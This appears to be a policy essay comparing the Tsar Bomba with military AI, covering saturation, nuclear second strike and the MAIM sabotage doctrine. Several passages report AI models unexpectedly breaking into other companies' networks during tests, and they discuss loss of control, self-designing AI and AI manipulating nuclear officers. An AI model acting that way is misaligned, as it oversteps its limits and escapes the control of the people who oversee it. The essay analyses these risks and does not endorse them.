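# Where to Stop with Military AI: The Tsar Bomba Comparison and the Search for a Threshold

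## The Tsar Bomba and the question it raises for AI

The Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, is the most powerful weapon ever exploded. The Soviet Union tested it on 30 October 1961 over Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, with a yield of about 50 megatons, the energy of 50 million tons of TNT. The nuclear arms race went on for decades, but nobody has tested a larger bomb. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence, whose capabilities are also growing fast. The bomb's history raises the question of whether there is a point at which states or developers should stop seeking more capable military AI, and how they would recognise it. The answer depends partly on why bombs stopped getting larger.

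### The bomb

The decision came from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier. On 10 July 1961 he told the country's weapons scientists that he meant to resume nuclear testing, which both superpowers had suspended at the end of 1958. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that further tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev rebuked him for meddling in politics. Accounts of the meeting differ on who proposed a 100-megaton bomb. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history based on Soviet memoirs and declassified American files, reports that Khrushchev seized on the idea and wanted the bomb to hang over the capitalists "like a sword of Damocles".

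Sakharov's team had less than four months. To save time, they put a new, more efficient design inside a huge casing left over from a bomb that another Soviet laboratory had built in 1956 and never tested. In a bomb of this kind, a fission explosion compresses fusion fuel until it ignites, and the resulting neutrons split atoms in a surrounding layer of uranium. Splitting the uranium would have supplied about half of the 100 megatons and most of the radioactive fallout. For the test, Sakharov replaced the uranium with lead, which halved the yield. He had calculated in 1958 that even a "clean" explosion would cause some 6,600 premature deaths per megaton worldwide over 8,000 years, and he held himself partly responsible for them.

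The finished bomb weighed about 27 tonnes and was 8 metres long. It hung beneath a modified Tu-95 bomber, which technicians had painted white to reflect the heat of the blast. A parachute slowed the bomb's fall to give the crew time to get away. It exploded about 4,000 metres above the ground with more than 3,300 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The fireball grew to almost 10 kilometres wide, the cloud rose to nearly 70 kilometres, and radio contact with the test site failed for 40 minutes.

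Khrushchev wanted to look strong. The crisis over Berlin was coming to a head, and he judged the new American president, John F. Kennedy, to be weak. But the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles in service that could reach the United States, which held many times more nuclear weapons. One enormous explosion was a quick way to draw attention from that gap, and Khrushchev announced it in advance to a Communist Party congress. Sakharov wanted "an absolute record", hoping that nobody would then ask for another series of atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union nevertheless went on testing for another year, and its 1962 tests included the four largest explosions in history after the Tsar Bomba.

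### The American response

The Kennedy administration publicly dismissed the bomb. The White House called the test a political act and said the United States had studied such weapons years earlier and found that they "would not provide an essential military capability". For a long time, most accounts repeated this view. But Wellerstein found in declassified files that American officials took very large bombs seriously before the test and for years after it.

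Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the American hydrogen bomb, proposed weapons of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons as early as 1954. By 1957 a 60-megaton bomb was the top priority of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers. The Soviet announcement revived these plans. Twelve days before the test, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy that the United States could have a 100-megaton bomb in its stockpile within six months to a year if the work got top priority. The bomb would weigh about 14 tonnes, roughly half as much as the Soviet one. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory wanted to reconsider yields from 50 to 1,000 megatons. Early in 1962 a scientist at another laboratory, Sandia, remarked drily that the military would feel good with a few such bombs in the stockpile "even though no known targets justify such weapons".

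The interest reached Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, who in March 1963 set a formal requirement for the largest yield that a B-52 bomber could carry without new tests. Seaborg replied that the laboratories could enlarge an existing bomb to 50 megatons, perhaps 65, and deliver the first one in 1966. So neither government treated the explosion of October 1961 as a limit. The Soviets had not promised to stop there, and nobody had proposed that the United States match such a promise.

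### Why the bombs stopped growing

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ruled out proper tests of very large bombs. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Very large bombs could not be tested underground, because the fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of nearly 5 kilometres and the deepest mine in the world goes down about 4. Kennedy had to choose between the treaty and a properly tested superbomb, and he chose the treaty. McNamara, who had asked for the bomb in March, defended the ban before Congress by arguing that the United States had "no great interest" in very high yields.

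There were also military reasons to prefer smaller bombs. A missile can carry only so much weight. A bomb's weight is roughly proportional to its yield, but its blast radius grows far more slowly, so several small warheads do more damage than one large warhead of the same total weight. Missiles also became more accurate, and a warhead that lands closer to its target needs less yield to destroy it. Over the following years, both countries built their arsenals around smaller warheads, which they could place on submarines or mount several to a missile, each with its own target.

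Even so, very large bombs kept some of their appeal. In 1964 the Defense Department still held privately that very high yields were "significantly superior" against deeply buried bunkers. American laboratories worked towards being able to test a device of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days of an order, in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. For about a decade they kept two oversized test casings ready, one so big that it would have hung half outside a B-52. In 1976 Sandia gave the transporter for the other casing to NASA.

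The Tsar Bomba's yield was small compared with that of the whole American arsenal. Wellerstein estimates that the arsenal's total yield peaked at about 20,000 megatons in 1960, equal to 400 Tsar Bombas, a year before the Soviet Union tested the bomb. The total fell below 5,000 megatons only in the early 1990s and was about 2,000 in 2021, which would still be enough to devastate the planet. These totals overstate how far the danger shrank, because smaller and more accurate warheads do more damage per megaton.

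Wellerstein concludes that the two sides gave up very large bombs because they were awkward to use and made the arms race look ridiculous in a way that thousands of smaller ones did not, rather than out of horror at their size. On this account, the ceiling on yield held because the two governments lost little by accepting it. They had better uses for the same effort, and the race moved on to numbers, accuracy and multiple warheads. This complicates the use of the Tsar Bomba as a model of restraint. It became a stopping point only in hindsight, and only for yield, which was one of several measures on which the superpowers were competing.

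### What counts as military AI

A bomb's yield can be expressed as one number, but military AI covers a much more mixed set of things. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a study group at Harvard, defines AI as digital or physical systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as perception, learning and decision-making. Military AI is any such system that armed forces use. Much of it is unglamorous, like DART, a program the American military used to plan transport and supplies during the 1991 Gulf War. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke report in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe that the Pentagon's research agency claimed DART alone had repaid thirty years of investment in AI. They expect many near-term uses to stay in areas like logistics and maintenance.

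The military uses of AI that matter most in deciding where to stop are those closer to the use of force. One is target recognition, where software identifies vehicles, buildings or people in images and sensor data. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to automate this work, at first with Google. The data company Palantir later took over the project, which grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many kinds of military data. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

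Decision support goes further and recommends what to do, while a person formally decides. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The commander still chooses among the options, but it is less clear how much of a choice this is when the options arrive in seconds.

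An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons already exist. Maas and colleagues point to close-in weapon systems, automatic guns that serve as a ship's last defence against missiles, which dozens of countries have used for years. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, because a person would react too late. It works in a narrow setting, at sea and against targets that are easy to tell from other objects. An autonomous weapon that hunts for people or vehicles in a town has a far harder task.

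General-purpose models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the newest kind of military AI. An analyst can use the same model for a school essay or an intelligence report. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN, citing unnamed sources. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The model did not need to be extraordinary for this to happen, because people believed what it wrote.

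Official ambitions go well beyond such tools. In November 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's central AI office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in all strategically important work. The new name is evidence of what the government wants, but little evidence of what its systems can do. Outside experts have asked the office to publish more about its activities, as its predecessor did.

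### Four things a "Tsar Bomba of AI" could mean

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common in Washington. Gibbons (2026) gives examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the comparison helps where it draws attention to how few people make the decisions. It fits less well when applied to how the harm happens, because a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, whereas much of the harm from an AI model would come later, through people who misuse it after a company releases it.

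The Manhattan Project began a race, while the Tsar Bomba raises the question of where one kind of growth should end. For military AI, that question has at least four versions, which differ in what goes wrong and in who would have a reason to stop.

A "Tsar Bomba of AI" could be a system too powerful to be useful. This comes closest to what happened with bombs. If more capability adds no military value beyond some level, a state that notices will stop out of self-interest, with or without a treaty. Some critics already doubt the returns on military AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed against Iran even with help from AI, but his argument is about what bombing can achieve. A campaign can fail for political reasons even if its software works well, and better software might still be useful for other purposes.

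The phrase could also mean a system that threatens a rival's survival, which would be very useful to the state that had it. Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after being hit first, known as a second strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could locate all of a country's hardened and mobile missile launchers, and warns that leaders who see this coming may take preventive action. The paper distinguishes that case from an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive advantage would require, among other things, an extremely rapid leap in military capability rather than gradual improvement. In this case the rival would demand a stop, while the state in the lead would have every incentive to continue.

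People might instead build a system they cannot control. The bomb offers no parallel, since a larger bomb is no more likely than a small one to act against its crew. With AI, recent events give the concern some basis. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. These incidents show capable systems doing things nobody intended, although the models were not running weapons and the incidents do not show that their operators could no longer correct them. If loss of control is the danger, the builder is exposed along with everyone else, so even a state that expects to win the race has a reason to hold back.

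Finally, AI could make crises too fast to stop. A speaker on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez describes a possible tipping point at which combat moves too quickly for people to respond, and asks how anyone would end a war fought at that speed. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that existing systems could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information during a nuclear crisis. The false report about the Chinese ship lends them some support, since a single analyst with a language model was enough to set a military operation in motion. On their view, limiting the power of future models would leave much of the danger in place. Armed forces would also have to decide where not to use today's models, and how much time a person should get to check a report before anyone acts on it.

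## Does military AI stop being useful at some level of power?

Saturation is the level beyond which more of a capability adds no military value, so an armed force that reaches it can stop there without losing anything. Diminishing returns are a weaker condition, in which each further step adds less than the one before but still adds something. Explosive yield shows both saturation and diminishing returns.

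### Why explosive yield levels off

The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume of air that grows with the cube of the distance. Hafemeister's *Science and society test VIII*, an early-1980s paper on the physics of the arms race, uses this to show that the blast pressure at any point depends on the yield divided by the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance at which the blast still destroys a brick house therefore takes eight times the yield. The area of destruction grows with the square of that distance, and so with the yield to the power of 2/3.

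The Tsar Bomba had about 3,300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so its blast reached about 15 times as far and covered about 220 times the area. Dividing a fixed yield equally among *n* warheads multiplies the total area they destroy by the cube root of *n*, so ten 10-megaton bombs cover about 2.15 times the area of one 100-megaton bomb.

Against a hardened target, such as a missile in an underground silo, accuracy matters more than yield. Witnesses before the US Senate in the debate on the SALT II arms treaty compared missiles by their "lethality":

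K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the yield, and CEP (circular error probable) is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving the miss distance makes K four times as large. Getting the same gain from a bigger explosion takes eight times the yield, because 8^(2/3) = 4.

Hafemeister applies this formula to a Soviet warhead of 0.75 megatons, with a typical miss of about 280 metres, aimed at an American silo. The silo can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, while about 5 are enough to destroy a brick house. If the missile works, it has a 65% chance of destroying the silo. Cutting the miss distance by a tenth improves that chance by 11.3%, while adding a tenth to the yield improves it by only 3.8%. With ten times the yield, the same formula gives a chance of about 99%. A further tenfold increase, to 75 megatons, could add less than one percentage point, since one warhead can destroy at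 most one silo.

American weapons roughly followed this formula. Between 1954 and 1970 the typical miss shrank from about 5 miles to a quarter of a mile, and the yield of a warhead fell about a hundredfold. The formula would have allowed an 8,000-fold cut for the same effect. Hafemeister infers that the extra yield went into overcoming hardened silos and raising the odds of success. The point at which more yield stopped being useful therefore rose as the other side hardened its targets. Planners also kept very large warheads where they still saw a use for them. According to The National Interest's *How the Cold War Arms Race Meant Bigger and Bigger Bombs*, only 3% of the superpowers' weapons exceeded four megatons, but the Soviet Union put a warhead of more than 20 megatons on its R-36 missile, which could destroy a deeply buried target or a whole city.

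### The argument for an AI equivalent

The idea that armed forces will stop improving military AI out of self-interest rests on three premises:

1. The military value of AI levels off at some level of capability.
2. States can see that it has levelled off.
3. Stopping there costs them little.

Even large bombs met these conditions only roughly. Both governments could do the arithmetic, yet Wellerstein found that McNamara was still asking for a bigger bomb in 1963.

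### Where AI may level off and where it may not

Target recognition cannot be more than 100% accurate, and in practice its limit is lower because blurred images, camouflage and outdated records cause errors that a better model cannot remove. Near this limit, even a large improvement in the model changes little. The last few errors can still matter when a force strikes many targets. Among 13,000 targets, an error rate of 1% means 130 wrong strikes and a rate of 0.1% means 13. An enemy can also lower the limit with better camouflage, much as harder silos restored some of the value of higher-yield warheads.

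The benefit of speed probably levels off sooner. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI cut the time it took to get a threat warning to an American cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to a general cited in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is a large gain for the crew, but cutting the delay again to a fifth of a second would help very little, because the pilot needs longer than that to read the warning and turn.

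AI can also plan strikes faster than a military can supply the weapons for them. Arquilla describes a US Air Force ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave under four seconds for each decision. In the opening weeks against Iran, the actual rate was about 500 a day, or just under three minutes per target. At the rate the Air Force hopes for, the 13,000 targets of the main campaign would have taken 13 hours. But firing one Tomahawk cruise missile at each target would use up about ten years of Pentagon purchases in the first hour. Once planning exceeds the rate at which aircraft can fly and factories can replace missiles, speeding it up mostly adds to the list of targets waiting to be hit.

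Cyber operations do not have this limit. An attacker can copy a program at almost no cost, so a shortage of missiles does not constrain the operation. Defenders also repair the flaws that attackers exploit, so attackers have to find new ones. A state may at one point have all the access it wants to a rival's networks, but it cannot count on keeping that access with its existing tools.

It is even harder to argue that AI's usefulness levels off in weapons research. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced by a century at today's pace, and the newest American missile submarines would have to hide from sensors that nobody expected during the submarines' service lives. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Engineers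 would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea, which AI may not speed up nearly as much.

The submarine example also suggests that the usefulness of military AI may not follow a smooth curve. A navy that can find half of a rival's missile submarines is still exposed to retaliation from the other half. Finding a few more does little to reduce that threat, but finding the last one could remove it. A state that stopped halfway because the returns looked poor would have mistaken a temporary plateau for the point where more capability stops being useful.

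AI that helps build better AI could make the returns increase, at least for a time, because each gain speeds up the next. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed concern in June 2026 that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow this. Even so, it is difficult to name a level of power at which an armed force would have no use for faster progress in everything else.

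### What AI did and did not achieve against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) conclude in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting". US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, ranked targets using Maven, a system with Anthropic's model Claude built into it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

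Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. He says AI helped shorten some processes from hours or days to seconds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says Iranian ballistic missile and drone attacks had each fallen 90% by 19 March. The campaign killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day.

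In classified assessments from early May, however, intelligence agencies estimated that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. About 90% of its underground missile facilities were at least partly working again. The White House denied that Iran had rebuilt its forces and repeated that they had been "crushed".

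Part of the reason was that the Pentagon had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers. It wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so its planners often chose to block the entrances instead. The United States also used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, close to the number it had left, and more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, which would take over two years to replace at the 2025 production rate. Better target lists would not have relieved these shortages.

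The clearest case of saturation came in July, after two weeks of renewed strikes around the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper recommended stopping because the bombing had reached the limit of its effectiveness, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which cites unnamed sources quoted by Axios. His forces had already struck most of the designated targets. About 20% of the targets from Epic Fury remained, but attacking them meant returning to major combat, and he saw no purpose in continuing without a decision to do so. President Trump paused the strikes that week, influenced also by a shortage of interceptors and by Omani mediation.

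Cooper's advice fits the argument for self-interested stopping well, but it was the bombing campaign that had saturated, not military AI. American commanders had also run out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, without today's AI. The pause did not last. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by late November the two countries were again exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and that Iran still claimed control of the strait.

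Observers draw opposite lessons about AI from the Iran war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Arquilla, who blames the military's obsession with tempo, broadly agrees. Ferguson thinks the United States lost because it had too little AI. He argues that with tens of thousands of coordinated AI-enabled drones a day, it could have found many more mobile launchers and perhaps kept the strait open. He points to Ukraine, which makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026.

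Ferguson's alternative war is hypothetical, and it would have depended mostly on factories. But he has a point about the mobile launchers, because hitting them depends on finding them in time. The failures in Iran had different causes, and more capable AI would have helped with only some of them. It might have found launchers on the move, but it would not have produced bunker-busting bombs or given Washington a political settlement to aim for.

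A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 150 people, 120 of them children. Arquilla attributes it to data that predated the school and that nobody had checked against recent satellite images. The Pentagon has not published its findings. A faster system using the same data would have made the same mistake, but a system that compared old records with new images might have prevented it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features.

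### Whether a state could tell

Bomb physicists could calculate the value of another megaton, but armed forces have no such formula for AI and tend to count what is easy to count. For its 90% figure, the Pentagon pointed to the fall in missile launches, not the number of missiles destroyed, according to a report on the intelligence by KQ2, an American television station. Launches also fall when the other side saves its missiles or cannot get them out of a blocked tunnel. In early May, a US official put Iran's remaining missiles at about 70% of the prewar stock, while Trump put them at 18 or 19%, according to an earlier report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

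Public claims in wartime are partly propaganda, and commanders may know better in private, as Cooper evidently did in July. But he could see how much of his target list was left, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the value of a better model. Lewis advises assessing the effects of every operation that involves AI, because otherwise a force cannot know "whether your tools are making things better or worse".

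Evidence of that kind is scarce even for the oldest systems. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase. In November 2026, years after the experiments and with Maven already in wide use, an outside investigator was still trying to establish the technology's effect.

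A plateau may also be temporary. Pruet and colleagues compare AI with the early use of electricity, when factory owners only replaced their central steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came after they reorganised the work. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told them that the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it: "if your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." A general who sees no benefit from a better model may therefore have reached saturation, or may command an organisation that has not yet learned to use it. People inside the organisation can't tell which until somebody reorganises the staff and tries again.

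### What a state would give up by stopping

A government loses little when it stops funding improvements to a military AI function that is already good enough. If AI already identifies more targets than the Pentagon has missiles to strike, the Pentagon can spend the money on missiles instead. No government needs persuading to do that, and it hardly counts as restraint, because the effort moves to whatever limits the force next, as it did when larger bombs stopped being useful.

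A state that stopped developing the underlying AI because one function no longer benefited would also lose improvements in all the others. The model that ranks targets may also write software, translate intercepted messages and plan fuel deliveries, whereas the casing for a 100-megaton bomb had no second use. Pruet and colleagues observe that specialised military systems are increasingly giving way to general ones. Companies would meanwhile keep improving their commercial models, and falling computing costs would make the next version easier to adopt.

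Stopping is also harder when rivals continue. One country's 50-megaton bomb would work just as well if another country built a 100-megaton bomb, but drones and software are often used directly against each other. Ferguson argues that only AI-enabled defences could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones. If he is right, a defence that is good enough today stops being good enough when the attacker improves, so neither side can safely stop at its present level. The point at which more capability stops being useful would then depend on both sides, and would shift as the leading side advanced.

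### Can a general-purpose technology have a stopping point?

A more basic objection is that nuclear weapons are the wrong thing to compare AI with. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy "conceptually flawed" as a basis for policy, because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. The comparison is nonetheless popular among researchers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI.

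That article is mainly about proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the objection is even more damaging to the idea of a Tsar Bomba of AI. A model can be excellent at writing code, mediocre at judging an enemy's intentions and useless at repairing a truck. No single number measures its military power the way yield measures a bomb's, so AI, rather like electricity, has no single level of power at which it would stop being useful to a military.

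The objection is right about AI as a whole but less convincing about particular military functions, many of which do have scales. An air force can measure how long a warning takes to reach a pilot, how many vehicles its software misidentifies, or how many hours its staff needs to plan a day of strikes. Each of these can become good enough for a given task, and the two-second warning probably already is. Pruet and colleagues also argue that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any problem on which success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. If so, AI will reach a ceiling first in the functions with clear scales. Functions without them, such as strategy and diplomacy, would reach a ceiling last and be the hardest to judge.

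A capability that is already good enough for one use can become worth improving again when somebody finds another use for it. Pruet and colleagues mention the marine chronometer, an accurate clock for finding longitude at sea, which commercial shipping needed and which then extended the reach of European navies. A ship's captain would have had no use for a clock accurate to a billionth of a second, but Hafemeister calculated that a cruise missile able to measure satellite signals to about that precision might fix its position to within perhaps 10 metres. Timekeeping had been good enough for ships long before missiles made further precision valuable. An armed force that decides its AI is good enough is judging it by the uses it knows of, and would have to judge again whenever a new one appeared.

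## When an AI lead would threaten a rival's survival

A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough for a country to defeat or coerce any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. Most military advantages are smaller and leave a rival weaker but still able to defend itself. No government could safely ignore a foreign AI project that seemed likely to produce a decisive advantage, and some might use force to stop it.

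### What makes a lead decisive

Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. The political scientist James Fearon expects AI to bring similar gains to whoever first exploits it on the battlefield. But he argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that such gains matter much less against a nuclear power. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

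Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply the same reasoning to a country that loses the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If its nuclear deterrent still works, the loser can defend its own territory, so the defeat would be painful but survivable. The country would lose much of its influence elsewhere, because few would believe that it would start a nuclear war over a distant dispute. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

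Some people expect the winner to gain far more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI takes over AI research, and the leading country pulls further ahead. It then uses its lead to invent new weapons and build them in huge numbers, until it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get so far ahead. In April 2025, they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal the leading models if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of months could become enormous once AI does the research at machine speed. But even an enormous lead in AI would be decisive only if it could overcome a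 rival's nuclear weapons.

### Why second strike protects nuclear powers

Countries protect their second strike, the ability to retaliate after being hit first, by putting warheads on submarines, missile launchers that move by road, and bombers that can stay in the air. An attacker that cannot destroy all of these at about the same time must expect to lose cities.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the bigger, stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. A government facing invasion cares a great deal, which is why second-strike capability protects a country's own territory better than it protects anything else.

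To escape retaliation, an attacker needs near-perfect results. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% risk that at least one survives to fire. Raising the chance to 99% per submarine still leaves a risk of almost 10%. But the chances may not be independent, because a new sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design. This calculation may therefore understate the danger of a breakthrough in detection.

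### How AI might undo it

The most direct method would be to find and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, track them until its own weapons arrived, and deal with bombers and hidden stores of warheads. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligent AI could do this with better sensors and billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, partly because physics limits how far useful signals, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. A better model can get more out of a faint signal, but only if some of that signal reaches the sensor.

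The defender can also make the search harder with decoys and unpredictable movements. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, who argues that no computer may be able to combine the sensor data fast and well enough for such an attack. Another suggestion is to keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

The war with Iran suggests how difficult a disarming strike would be. American intelligence estimated that most of Iran's mobile launchers survived the AI-assisted campaign. The comparison is imperfect because the United States did not use nuclear weapons, but a disarming strike on a nuclear power would have to succeed almost completely, and within hours.

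An attacker might instead use AI to disable the networks that carry launch orders. It would have to get into systems that are separate from the internet and block every route an order could take. It would also have to follow up with a physical attack, because the defender could eventually repair its communications. Fearon recommends isolating these systems more rigorously and using printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. The weapons can run on technology from the 1950s, which leaves little to hack. The officers in the chain of command are harder to isolate. If AI could reliably blackmail or manipulate them, Fearon says he is not sure what anyone could do, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

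The remaining possibility is a missile defence good enough to make retaliation pointless. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The defence would have to stop almost everything, including decoys and missiles that change course in flight. Nuclear weapons can also arrive by other means. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that steers itself, partly because it worried about American missile defence. A desperate government could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities in advance. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields.

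Missile defence would be more useful after a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95% of a rival's 300 missiles, the defence would have to stop only the remaining 15. A country could therefore put a rival's second strike at risk without a perfect first strike or a perfect defence, although surviving torpedoes and smuggled bombs would still get past the interceptors.

Fearon's most convincing point is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. It involves thousands of uncertain steps that all have to work the first time, against an enemy who is trying to make them fail. Even a very capable AI would have no test data for estimating the odds, and a leader would have to risk whole cities on its estimate.

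Fearon's argument is weaker if the defender lacks time to adapt. He accepts that AI could improve a first strike against nuclear forces as they are deployed today, and that countries would then have to restore the protection of those forces. New submarines take years to build, while an advance in AI might take months. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also question how well anyone can predict the limits of superintelligence. They suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion, but not evidence that a disarming strike is possible.

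Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that countries worried about losing their weapons would move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. They might let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. Goldstein and Salib consider these measures plausible and extraordinarily dangerous, because they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A sensible stopping point would therefore have to come well before anyone could carry out a disarming strike.

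### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of a decisive advantage could itself produce a stopping point. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has five steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even nuclear ones.
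2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the system peacefully.
3. They would be able to watch and disrupt the project, because advanced AI needs huge data centres, scarce chips and companies whose security is often poor.
4. They would therefore sabotage it before it succeeded, starting with milder measures and going as far as missile strikes if necessary.
5. Expecting this, each state would hold back from the kind of project most likely to provoke an attack.

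They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without people doing the research. The red line concerns how a state develops AI, so a country could cross it without building any new weapons, even through a project that its makers described as purely commercial.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would act first, to prevent a danger that had not yet arrived. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has looked less reassuring since the war with Iran, and China and the United States could do each other far more damage.

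#### Seeing the line

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence needs red lines that rivals can monitor and understand, as well as the ability and will to act on them. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI can take over research one task at a time, so there may be no single step that looks like the moment to attack. Rendall and colleagues think AI engineers' heavy use of coding agents may already be an early stage of this process.

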